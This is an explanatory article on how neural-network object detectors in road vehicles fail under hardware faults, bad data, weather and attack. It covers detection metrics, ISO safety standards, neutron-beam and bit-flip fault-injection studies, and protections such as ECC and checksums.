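# Object detection in road vehicles under hardware faults, bad data, bad weather and attack, and what carries over to aviation

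## How a vehicle detects objects and what can go wrong

Object detection means finding the objects in an image or other sensor reading, drawing a box around each one and naming its class. Road vehicles use it to locate cars, cyclists, pedestrians and signs. Camera-based emergency braking depends on it, and so does nearly everything a self-driving car does. The detector is now usually a deep neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled images, so programmers don't specify what a pedestrian looks like.

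Detectors of this kind work very well, but their mistakes are hard to predict. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues (2020), of Mälardalen University and the aircraft maker Saab, examine the problem from an aviation perspective in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*. They consider neural networks far better than any other method at detecting and classifying objects. They also conclude that only the most valuable uses justify putting a neural network into a safety-critical system, because making one fail safely is so difficult.

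### From a camera frame to the brakes

A frame from a forward-facing camera is stored in the computer as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer of the network slides small grids of weights across the frame. Weights are stored parameters that stay fixed once training ends. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum, usually set to zero if negative, is called an activation (some papers say "neuron"). Each of the dozens of layers that follow does the same with the activations of the layer before it. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to wheels, legs or whole objects.

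A hardware fault can corrupt a network's weights or its activations. The network uses the same weights for every frame, so a corrupted weight stays wrong until the system reloads the network, whereas a corrupted activation normally lasts only for the frame being processed.

The last layers turn activations into candidate boxes, each with coordinates, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family do this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain something, then classify each one. Both kinds usually produce several boxes for the same car. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the most confident remaining box. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and skip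 this step.

The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame and estimates how each object is moving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the typical steps that follow. The system combines camera data with lidar (laser ranging), radar, satellite positioning and maps, predicts where other road users will go, generates candidate trajectories and sends settings to the steering, throttle and brakes. A separate checking channel can approve the proposed action, reject it or switch to a fallback that puts the car into a low-risk state.

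A wrong box does not immediately cause an accident, because the tracker can keep track of a pedestrian for a frame or two without a detection, and radar may pick up what the camera lost. But the system has little time to recover. In *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, a slide deck from the chip maker NVIDIA, Saxena (2021) assumes 30 frames per second and a tolerance of three lost frames, or 100 milliseconds. A car at 75 miles an hour travels 11 feet (about 3.4 metres) in that time.

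### Scoring a detector

Scoring a detector requires a rule for when a box counts as having found an object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the detector's box and the object's true box overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels, the boxes together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200, and the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.43. Under the common threshold of 0.5, only the first box counts as a match, although anyone looking at the picture would say that the second had found the car too.

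In a hypothetical frame with five real cars, A to E, the detector outputs six boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence.

| Confidence | Nearest real car | IoU | Result at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A | 0.88 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | B | 0.81 | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.75 | none (a shadow) | 0 | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
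| 0.70 | C | 0.67 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.55 | D | 0.43 | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | E | 0.71 | true positive | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

A false positive is a detection with no real object behind it, and a false negative is a real object that the detector missed. The misplaced box on car D is a false positive, and car D itself counts as a false negative. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found. Both depend on where engineers set the confidence threshold. If they discard every box below 0.5, precision and recall are both 0.60, and the car has a misplaced box for D and no box for E. If they keep the box at 0.40, recall rises to 0.80.

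Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, taken over all confidence thresholds. By convention, the precision used at each recall level is the highest precision at that recall or above. In this example, AP is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.68. The last fifth of the recall range adds nothing because the detector doesn't detect car D at any threshold. This score is AP50, which means that a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5. If a match required 0.75, only A and B would count and AP would fall to 0.40. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes and, in many benchmarks, over a range of IoU thresholds.

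AP is good for ranking detectors but rather poor for judging danger. It gives every object the same weight, whereas Saxena says a car needs 100% accuracy for objects in and around its planned path and 0% for distant objects away from it. AP can also understate the damage from a hardware fault, because false boxes that rank below every true one leave it unchanged. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study that injects faults into detectors, reports an error rate alongside AP.

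The same study treats a missed object and an invented one as equally capable of causing harm. A vehicle can hit a pedestrian it failed to detect, or brake hard in front of a lorry because it detected an obstacle that wasn't there. The two errors are still worth counting separately. Salako and Muhammad found that when an operator's logs record only that a safety classifier failed, without the type of failure, even assessors who try to use the logs cautiously can end up with dangerously optimistic reliability claims.

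### Four groups of causes

Forsberg and colleagues divide research on neural networks in road vehicles into reliability and security. Reliability covers the training and validation data, physical errors in the network (mostly transient faults), and input distorted by snow, heavy rain or fog. Security covers attacks. These four groups of causes differ in who or what is at fault and in how many vehicles they affect.

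Every network starts with data. Each pixel in a 512 × 512 colour image has 2^24 possible values, so the number of possible images is 2 raised to a power of about 6.3 million. No training set covers more than a tiny fraction of these, which is why Forsberg and colleagues argue that engineers can describe a network's behaviour only statistically. Labelling is also tedious and prone to error. If cyclists with trailers are missing from the training images, or labellers overlooked them, every car that runs the resulting network has the same weakness. Wrong labels in the test set make the network's score unreliable, so testing may not reveal the problem.

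A random hardware fault, by contrast, affects one chip in one car. Even a flawlessly trained network can compute the wrong answer if a stored bit changes.

When the input is degraded, the network and the chip still work as built, but the frame carries less information or looks unlike anything in the training data. Researchers use the term image corruption for degradation that nobody designed to deceive the network, such as fog, snow, blur or sensor noise. More training can only partly help, because some of the information never reaches the sensor. Forsberg and colleagues expect that a system for poor visibility will need several kinds of sensor, since no single kind can see through snow, fog and heavy rain.

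In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters the input or the scene to make the network err, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers can also tamper with the training data before the network goes into service.

The groups overlap. Fog does more harm to a network trained only on clear days, so it is partly a data problem, and an attacker who can reach the chip may flip bits deliberately. The type of error doesn't reveal the cause, because problems in any group can lead to a box that is missing, extra, misplaced or of the wrong class.

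### Faults, and whether anyone notices them

Hardware engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which people often mix up in everyday speech. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for production road vehicles, defines the terms in its first volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018). A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail. An error is a difference between a computed value and the correct one. A failure is the end of the intended behaviour. In a detector, a flipped bit in memory would be the fault, the wrong activation it causes would be an error, and a car that does not brake for a pedestrian would be the failure.

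A transient fault, or soft error, is a temporary disturbance that leaves no physical damage, typically a flipped bit. A particle strike can cause one. A permanent fault persists. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a logic gate that outputs a wrong value for one clock cycle (transient) or is stuck at a fixed value (permanent). Intermittent faults come and go, often in a part that is about to break. Transient faults are far more frequent than permanent ones. Saxena puts the raw rate at tens of thousands of failures per billion hours for transient faults and hundreds for permanent faults.

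Many faults are masked, meaning that they change nothing that matters, for example because a later layer sets the affected activation to zero. The rest cause either silent data corruption (SDC), which is a wrong output with no warning, or a detectable uncorrectable error (DUE), which the system detects but cannot repair. Examples of a DUE are a crash or a memory word with more flipped bits than its protection can handle. That protection is often an error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to detect and repair flips. A common scheme can repair one flipped bit in a word, and can detect two but not repair them.

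Researchers worry most about silent errors. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) put faults into the graphics processor of a driving system and found that detected errors were more common than silent ones, but expected backup systems to deal with the detected ones. That is reasonable if the backup exists and takes over fast enough. The system still loses frames during a detected crash, and in a car without a driver nobody else is watching the road in the meantime.

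Most of the evidence on these questions comes from fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose in a test. If 1% of injected bit flips corrupt the output, then 1% is the chance of a corrupted output once a flip has happened, not the share of frames that are wrong on the road. The failure rate is that chance multiplied by the rate at which flips occur.

### Hardware targets, and what they leave out

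Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) gives airbags and antilock brakes as examples of ASIL D, and brake lights and active suspension as examples of lower levels.

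The level determines how much random hardware failure the standard tolerates. The unit is FIT, failures in time, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) lists these targets:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault coverage | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
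| Latent-fault coverage | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Remaining failure rate | at most 100 FIT | at most 100 FIT | at most 10 FIT |

A single-point fault can defeat a safety goal by itself. The hardware can meet the coverage target by tolerating such faults in its design or, as *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020) notes, by using protective mechanisms such as ECC. A latent fault, for instance in the protective mechanism, goes unnoticed until a second fault makes it matter.

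Ten FIT is one failure in 100 million hours. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive an hour a day, that is one failure every 100 days. Saxena compares it with the rate of fatal crashes on US roads in 2015, which he converts to 283 FIT at an average speed of 25 miles an hour and 566 FIT at 50. The comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because crashes have many causes and the target covers only random hardware failures.

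Coverage of 99% does not guarantee 10 FIT, because with a raw fault rate of 20,000 FIT it would still leave 200. To reach 10 FIT from that rate, all but one in 2,000 of the faults would have to be harmless or caught. At 30 frames per second, 10 FIT allows about one dangerous failure in ten trillion frames. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the computers in automated vehicles are so much more complex than older control units that many of the standard's detailed analysis techniques become very burdensome or even impossible.

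A chip could meet all of these targets and still run a detector that misses pedestrians at dusk. The hardware volume, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2018), explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) counts this exclusion among the standard's main limits for automated driving, because a component with no faults may still be unable to interpret its surroundings.

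A different standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that case. It deals with hazards from functional insufficiencies, where either the specification was inadequate or the system as built does not perform well enough. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or spray from a lorry, that turn an insufficiency into a hazard. They also have to estimate the risk from scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. Most data problems and nearly all weather problems fall under this standard. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so deliberate attacks need separate treatment. ISO/PAS 8800 came later and gives guidance specific to AI. Salako and Muhammad explain that it adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI components. ISO has marked both of those earlier standards for revision.

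Whether a detector is good enough depends on where and when the car drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds that the makers designed the system for. A shuttle might have an ODD of mapped city streets, in daylight, in dry weather, below 50 kilometres an hour. The makers need evidence that detection works in fog only if the ODD includes fog. If it doesn't, the vehicle still has to recognise fog and stop or hand over control. The remedies in ISO 21448 include restricting a function and handing over authority, which may be the only ones available for a detector that fails in heavy snow.

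## Detection networks in a neutron beam

Cosmic rays cause many of the transient faults in computers at ground level. These fast particles from space, mostly protons, hit the nuclei of air atoms high in the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons, some of which reach the ground. Rech (2022), in *Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars*, gives the standard figure of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level. The rate is higher at the altitudes where aircraft fly.

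A neutron has no electric charge and usually passes straight through a chip. Occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus, and the charged fragments of that collision leave a trail of free charge. If enough of it collects at a transistor that should be off, the transistor briefly conducts. In a memory cell, that can flip the stored bit, and the wrong value stays until something overwrites or repairs it. In arithmetic circuits, it produces a short voltage pulse, which matters only if a register captures it.

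A large fleet would have these events often, even though they are rare in any one car. At a raw rate of 20,000 FIT, which is within the range Saxena gives for transient faults, a car would have one upset every 50,000 hours, or about every 137 years if driven an hour a day. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would have about two upsets a day. Most would change nothing, but if 1% led to a wrong detection, the fleet would have one wrong detection every 50 days, and a mechanic who inspected the car afterwards would find no damage.

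### How a beam test works

Waiting 137 years for a data point is impractical, so researchers put a running computer in front of a neutron beam. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments at two facilities, ChipIR at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in the UK and LANSCE at Los Alamos in the US. Both produce neutrons with a spread of energies similar to that in the atmosphere, but at a much higher intensity, about 3.5 million per square centimetre per second. An hour at that intensity delivers as many neutrons as roughly 110,000 years at sea level. The paper reports a total exposure equivalent to more than 380,000 years. That is less than its stated intensity and running times imply, so the boards may have received a weaker beam for much of the time.

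During a test, the graphics processor (GPU) runs the detector repeatedly, and the researchers compare its outputs with those of a fault-free run. If the program hangs, a watchdog program kills and restarts it. If the whole computer stops responding, a network-controlled switch turns the power off and on. The researchers kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs so that two faults would almost never hit the same run. Two faults in one run would be extremely unlikely on the road, and the results scale down to natural conditions only if that is also true in the beam.

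Suppose a detector gives 100 wrong outputs after 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre have hit the chip, which takes about eight hours at full intensity. Dividing the 100 errors by 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre gives 10^-9 square centimetres, the chip's effective target area for this kind of error. Multiplying that area by 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour gives 1.3 × 10^-8 errors per hour, or 13 FIT.

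A neutron beam can hit every transistor on the chip, including those in control circuits that fault-injection software can't reach. But researchers see only the final output and have to infer where the fault began. When NVIDIA tested GPU memory at ChipIR, the beam also damaged the devices and caused intermittent errors, according to ISIS, the neutron source that runs the instrument. The engineers had to separate these errors from the soft errors they wanted to measure.

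### Tolerable and critical errors

*Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Rech and colleagues, 2018; in the June 2019 issue of IEEE Transactions on Reliability) is the main study of object detectors in a neutron beam. It tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and the image classifier ResNet, a residual network, on three generations of NVIDIA hardware. Rech's slides on this work list the devices as the Tegra X1, an embedded chip; the Tesla K40, made for data centres; and the Titan X, a card for desktop computers. Crashes were more frequent than silent errors on all three.

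The researchers divide silent data corruptions (SDCs) into two kinds. A tolerable SDC changes the last layer's output values but not which objects are detected or how they are classified. For example, the box around a pedestrian may shift slightly. A critical SDC makes the network miss an object, detect one that isn't there or assign the wrong class. Rech's examples include a pedestrian who is no longer detected and a nonexistent elephant detected in the road.

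With memory protection off, most silent errors were tolerable. Only 8% were critical for the first version of YOLO on the K40, and 5% for Faster R-CNN. A network that copes with noisy images can usually cope with a slightly wrong activation too. Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times as many silent errors as YOLO, which Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute to their greater complexity. A network that does more computation uses more circuitry that a neutron can hit.

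### How one fault reaches many threads

A GPU is fast because it runs thousands of threads at once, each computing a small part of the result. A detector's layers suit this well because software can turn a convolution into a matrix multiplication. *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech, 2018) describes a procedure in which each patch of the image becomes a row of one matrix, each filter becomes a column of another, and the product of the two matrices contains the activations. In the networks that Fernandes dos Santos and Kritikakou's group tested, 70% to 86% of all operations were related to matrix multiplication.

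The GPU cuts the multiplication into tiles and gives each tile to a cluster of cores. Within a cluster, threads run in groups of 32, called warps, under a shared scheduler. If a neutron flips a bit in one thread's register, the result may be a single wrong number. If it hits the scheduler, all 32 threads can go wrong. If it sends threads to the wrong cluster or stops them from synchronising, it can corrupt the whole tile.

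*Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Rech, 2022) reports that on GPUs 43% of faulty convolutions had a single wrong element in the output matrix, 12% had several in one row or column (a line), and 45% had a rectangular block of them (a square). Squares do the most harm to detection. Rech compares the errors to corrupted pixels in an image, where a detector will probably still find the object if one pixel is corrupted but may well miss it if a group of pixels is.

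Injecting faults in software is cheaper than beam testing, but its accuracy depends on which faults are injected. When Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults into YOLOv3, a mix that included corruption of whole warps produced about the same share of critical errors as the beam. Single bit flips alone understated that share by a factor of 8.66 with 32-bit numbers and 3.53 with 16-bit numbers.

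### What memory protection does

ECC, the obvious defence, covers the registers, shared memory and caches on the two GPUs in the 2022 work, the K40 and the newer Tesla V100. It doesn't cover the scheduler or the arithmetic circuits, which cause many of the square errors. ECC therefore removes mostly single and line errors, which the network was likely to survive anyway.

*Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs* concludes that ECC greatly reduces SDCs but does not reduce the number of critical errors. This conclusion can be checked against the group's later figures for the K40. The conference paper *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) gives the SDC rate with ECC on as a percentage of the rate with it off, and Rech's slides give the critical share for all three networks.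 The last column below is the product of the two.

| Network on the K40 | SDCs with ECC on, per 100 with ECC off | Critical share, ECC off | Critical share, ECC on | Critical SDCs, ECC off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 21 | 8% | 61% | 8 → 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6 | 5% | 25% | 5 → 3.4 |
| ResNet | 22 | 8% | 16% | 8 → 3.5 |

(The longer 2022 paper describes the first column as reductions of 21%, 13.6% and 22%. That looks like a slip, since Rech writes of about ten times as many SDCs with ECC off.)

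For YOLOv1, ECC clearly didn't reduce critical errors. The papers give no event counts, so the apparent increase may be sampling noise. For the other two networks, the figures imply that ECC cut critical errors by about a third and by more than half. The claim that ECC leaves critical errors unchanged therefore seems too strong as a general rule. In all three networks, ECC removes far more harmless errors than harmful ones, so a large drop in SDCs will overstate the gain in safety.

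ECC also stops the program when it finds two flipped bits in a word, and with ECC on, the rate of detectable uncorrectable errors rose by up to 30% on the K40. However, Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, found that ECC reduced crashes from illegal memory addresses by up to 92% on the K40's generation of chips and up to 98% on the V100's, while failures to launch a program on the GPU increased.

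### NVIDIA's result with no silent errors

NVIDIA's own results look much better. *Resiliency of automotive object detection networks on GPU architectures* (Lotfi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2019) studied detectors for cars in work linked to ChipIR. Saxena, a co-author, summarised NVIDIA's beam tests in his 2021 slides. The detectors had a high rate of silent errors when ECC was off for both the external memory (DRAM) and the on-chip memory (SRAM). With ECC on for both, there were no silent errors because every fault was either masked or detected.

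The slides divide the unprotected results into SDC, masked and "inclusion", which they don't define, and they don't make clear which percentage belongs to which category. The largest share is 56%, so at least 44% of the outcomes were not masked.

NVIDIA saw no silent errors with ECC on, while the academic group saw many. The age of the chips could explain part of the difference. The K40 uses a 28-nanometre process, and Rech credits manufacturers with reducing the error rate of neural networks on their processors by orders of magnitude within a decade. But the V100, a 12-nanometre chip, still produced silent errors with ECC on when it ran YOLOv3, and 21% to 27% of them were critical. NVIDIA may have used a chip with better protection than the V100, but the slides don't include its name.

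Differences in what the tests covered help explain the unprotected results more than the zero errors with ECC on. On the K40, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues narrowed the beam to two centimetres to keep it off the external memory. NVIDIA included external memory in its ECC comparison, which would add errors when ECC was off. Even when turned on, ECC alone should leave the scheduler and arithmetic circuits exposed in both tests. But Saxena mentions "chip-level protections" and parity checks, so the NVIDIA chip may have had safeguards beyond ECC.

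Definitions could matter too. If NVIDIA counted an output as masked whenever the detected objects stayed the same, its count would exclude the errors that the academics call tolerable but still include critical ones.

The most important difference may be the amount of exposure. Saxena puts NVIDIA's at the equivalent of 2,000 years, or 17.5 million hours. At 20,000 FIT, that would produce only about 350 upsets, most of them presumably in memory, where ECC can repair them. It would not be surprising if none of the few that remain caused a silent error. As a rule of thumb, if no events occur in T hours, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/T. Here that is about 170 FIT, 17 times the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. The bound is higher if the fully protected runs made up only part of the 2,000 years. To show a rate below the limit, NVIDIA would have needed the equivalent of about 34,000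 years of exposure with no silent errors.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. NVIDIA's tests are good evidence that ECC removes most silent errors, but they are too short to show that the remaining rate is low enough for a car. The academic papers can't show this either, because they give only relative rates to protect commercially sensitive information.

### Checking the multiplication and the pooling

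Since ECC misses faults in the computing circuits, Fernandes dos Santos, Rech and colleagues tried to catch wrong results in software. Their first method adds checksums to the matrix multiplication, an idea that dates from 1984. Suppose the network has to multiply these two matrices:

| A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

Before multiplying, the program adds up the columns of A, which gives (4, 6). Multiplying that row by B gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the product. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them gives 41 and 93, which must equal the product's row sums. If a fault changes the 22 to 86, the first row adds up to 105 instead of 41, and the second column to 136 instead of 72. The error is where that row and column cross. Both sums are too high by 64, so the program subtracts 64 from that entry and carries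 on.

The checksums need much less computation than a second multiplication, because they add only one row and one column to matrices that may have thousands. They can also correct several errors in a single row or column. A 2 × 2 block of wrong values is harder to correct, because it has four unknown errors and the row and column sums provide only three independent equations. Simple checksums can detect these errors but can't always correct them. With real networks, the program also has to allow for rounding, or it would raise false alarms. In the study, the method corrected more than 87% of critical SDCs, but it doesn't protect the parts of the program outside matrix multiplication.

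The second method uses max-pooling layers, which shrink the data by dividing it into small blocks and passing on only the largest value in each. These layers often mask faults, because they drop corrupted values that are too small. But they always pass on a value that is far too large, so the researchers added a check. They recorded the largest values in fault-free runs. If a value about to pass through the layer is more than ten times the recorded maximum, the program reports an error and discards the frame. Rech says the check needs four extra variables and a trivial amount of computing time.

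The redesigned max-pooling layers detected up to 98% of critical SDCs. This is higher than the figure for the checksums, but the two measure different things, because the checksums repair the result and the pooling check discards it. Losing a frame is acceptable if the next one arrives in a thirtieth of a second and is uncorrupted. The check also needs max-pooling layers in the right places, and YOLOv3, for instance, mostly uses convolutions to shrink its data instead. Related methods limit activations elsewhere in the network, and some designs duplicate the whole computer.

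### Fewer bits per number

Detectors in vehicles often store numbers in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 to save time and power. *Impact of Reduced Precision in the Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that a fault injected into a register was more likely to change the detections when the numbers were shorter. In the beam, however, YOLOv3 on a V100 had up to half the error rate with 16-bit numbers.

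The size and layout of the numbers can explain both results. A 32-bit floating-point number has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set its scale and 23 bits for its digits. A 16-bit number has 1, 5 and 10. A random flip hits the sign or exponent 28% of the time in the longer format and 38% in the shorter one, and a flip in a digit bit also matters more when there are fewer digit bits. But the shorter numbers occupy half the memory and need less circuitry, so neutrons hit them less often. In these tests, the reduction in hits outweighed the greater sensitivity to each hit.

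8-bit integers have no exponent to corrupt. Rech reports that in tests of Google's TPU, a chip designed for neural networks, 91% of the wrong values were off by only one. Tensor cores, which are circuits for low-precision multiplication, have a less clear effect. On the V100, they lowered the rate of silent errors for 16-bit matrix multiplication but raised it by about 20% for 32-bit inputs, which the chip has to convert first. They increased crashes and other detected errors in both cases.

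### Tests on newer hardware

The K40 (2013) and V100 (2017) were designed for data centres, not cars. There is little public evidence on current automotive chips, particularly for recent YOLO versions and vision transformers, a newer type of network that relies less on convolution. *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024) reports the closest test, on a module from the Orin family, which NVIDIA also sells for vehicles. The test used protons instead of neutrons and examined parts of the module beyond the main chip.

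On smaller processors, the way a program divides its work still seems to affect how often it fails. *Radiation-Induced Soft Error Assessment of a Multithreaded MobileNet CNN Model* (2025) exposed a small image network to neutrons on a multicore processor, over more than 31,000 runs. Splitting the work among threads increased critical faults by up to five times. Slow (thermal) neutrons caused more events than fast ones. Some images were much more resistant to silent errors than others, so a test that uses only a few frames could give a misleading error rate.

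*Assessment of radiation induced soft error* tested an obstacle detector for uncrewed boats and recorded 77 failures from silent errors, including missed obstacles and false detections. Chip makers also still run beam tests on their own designs. In *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes under Neutron Beam*, Gupta, Lo and Callegari (2024) explain that NVIDIA uses the failure rates it measures at ChipIR to decide how much ECC logic to put into a chip.

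## Single bit flips injected into three detectors

Researchers can choose exactly which bit to flip in software, which they can't do with a neutron beam. A program picks one number in the network, flips one of its bits, runs the network on an image and compares the detections with those from a run without the flip. An ordinary computer can repeat this tens of thousands of times. Syed Qutub and colleagues, at Intel Labs and the Technical University of Munich, used this method in *Hardware faults that matter* to measure how a single flip affects three common detectors.

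### What one flip does to a number

The networks in the study store every weight and activation as a 32-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign. Eight exponent bits hold a whole number E between 0 and 255, and the remaining 23 bits, the mantissa, hold a fraction between 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + mantissa).

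For 0.5, E is 126 and the mantissa is zero. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first digit gives 11111110, or 254, and the value jumps from 2^−1 to 2^127. Other flips do much less:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Last exponent bit | 1.0 |
| First mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Last mantissa bit | about 0.50000006 (a change of 6 × 10^−8) |

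The number 1.5 has an E of 127, or 01111111, so flipping the top bit produces eight ones. The format reserves that pattern for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. The flip turns 1.5 into NaN, and 1.0, which has the same E, into infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads quickly, but a program can easily check for it.

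The size of the original number determines which bits are dangerous. The weights of a trained network cluster around zero. Every number between -2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and typical weights have 1s in the next few places. Changing one of those 1s to 0 only shrinks the weight towards zero, so the top bit is the only one that can make it enormous. Activations vary more in size. For an activation of 3.0, the stored exponent E is 128, or 10000000 in binary. Flipping the top bit makes the activation almost zero, but flipping the second gives 5.5 × 10^19 and flipping the third gives 1.3 × 10^10.

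The experiments fit this arithmetic. Qutub and colleagues found that almost all false boxes came from flips in the top exponent bit when the fault was in a weight, and from flips in the top three exponent bits when it was in an activation. Flips in the mantissa had no relevant effect.

### Three detectors, three sets of images

The researchers tested two one-stage detectors, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and from KITTI and Lyft, two sets recorded from cars. YOLOv3 ran on all three, RetinaNet on COCO, and Faster R-CNN on COCO and KITTI. The main tests used 1,000 images from each set, with 50,000 random single-bit flips in activations and 50,000 in weights.

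Each of these flips lasted for one image, which is realistic for an activation but generous for a weight.

### How average precision misleads

Average precision (AP) was a poor measure of the damage because a single bad image can lower it sharply. Suppose a detector finds all five cars in each of 1,000 images and outputs no false boxes, so its AP is 1.00. A fault then adds 1,000 ghost boxes to one image, all with higher confidence than any real detection. The AP calculation pools the boxes from all images and sorts them by confidence, so the ghost boxes come first. By the time the list includes all 5,000 cars, it has 6,000 boxes and the precision is 0.83. At each recall level, AP uses the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. Here that is always 0.83, so AP falls to 0.83.

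If the same ghosts ranked below every real detection, AP would stay at 1.00. If each of the 1,000 images had one high-confidence ghost, AP would again be 0.83, although the fault would now affect every image. Averaging over classes distorts the score further, because a few dozen ghosts can sharply lower the AP of a rare class, which counts as much in the average as the AP for cars.

Both kinds of error appeared in the results. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, weight faults cut AP50 from 89.4% to 34.4%, even though only 3.2% of the 1,000 images had corrupted predictions. The average confidence in those images was 1.00, compared with 0.52 for the same images without the fault, so the ghosts ranked at the top of the list of detections sorted by confidence.

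AP did not reflect the problem with Faster R-CNN. Its AP50 changed by no more than about 0.8%. For activation faults on KITTI, it changed by less than 0.1%, even though 0.7% of images were silently corrupted and those images lost a third of their correctly detected objects on average.

### Counting corrupted images

Qutub and colleagues propose counting images instead of boxes. Their image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection (IVMOD) has one version for silent data corruption (SDC) and one for detectable uncorrectable errors (DUE):

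IVMOD(SDC) = (1/N) × Σ [(FP_faulty ≠ FP_clean or FN_faulty ≠ FN_clean) and no NaN or infinity]

IVMOD(DUE) = (1/N) × Σ [NaN or infinity occurred]

N is the number of runs, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in an image. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. If 1,000 runs produce 30 images with a changed count and 9 with a NaN or infinity, the two rates are 3% and 0.9%.

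The new metric also ignores confidence when it matches boxes to objects. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall pairing. The usual AP procedure starts with the most confident box and gives it the best available object, which can leave a worse match for the next box. The new metric still requires an IoU of at least 0.5 and the right class for a match, but engineers can relax the class requirement, since a car should brake for a van even if the detector labels it a lorry.

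IVMOD has limitations too. It treats one extra box the same as 1,000, and it counts a fault as a corruption even if the fault removes an existing false positive. The formula also compares only totals. If a fault hid a pedestrian but made the detector find a car it had previously missed, neither total would change, though this should be rare with single flips. Calling every NaN or infinity detectable assumes that the car's software checks for them.

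### Weight faults and activation faults

Activation faults silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and weight faults 1.5% to 4.2%, depending on the network and dataset. NaN or infinite values appeared in about 0.9% of YOLOv3's activation tests and in no more than about 0.1% of the others.

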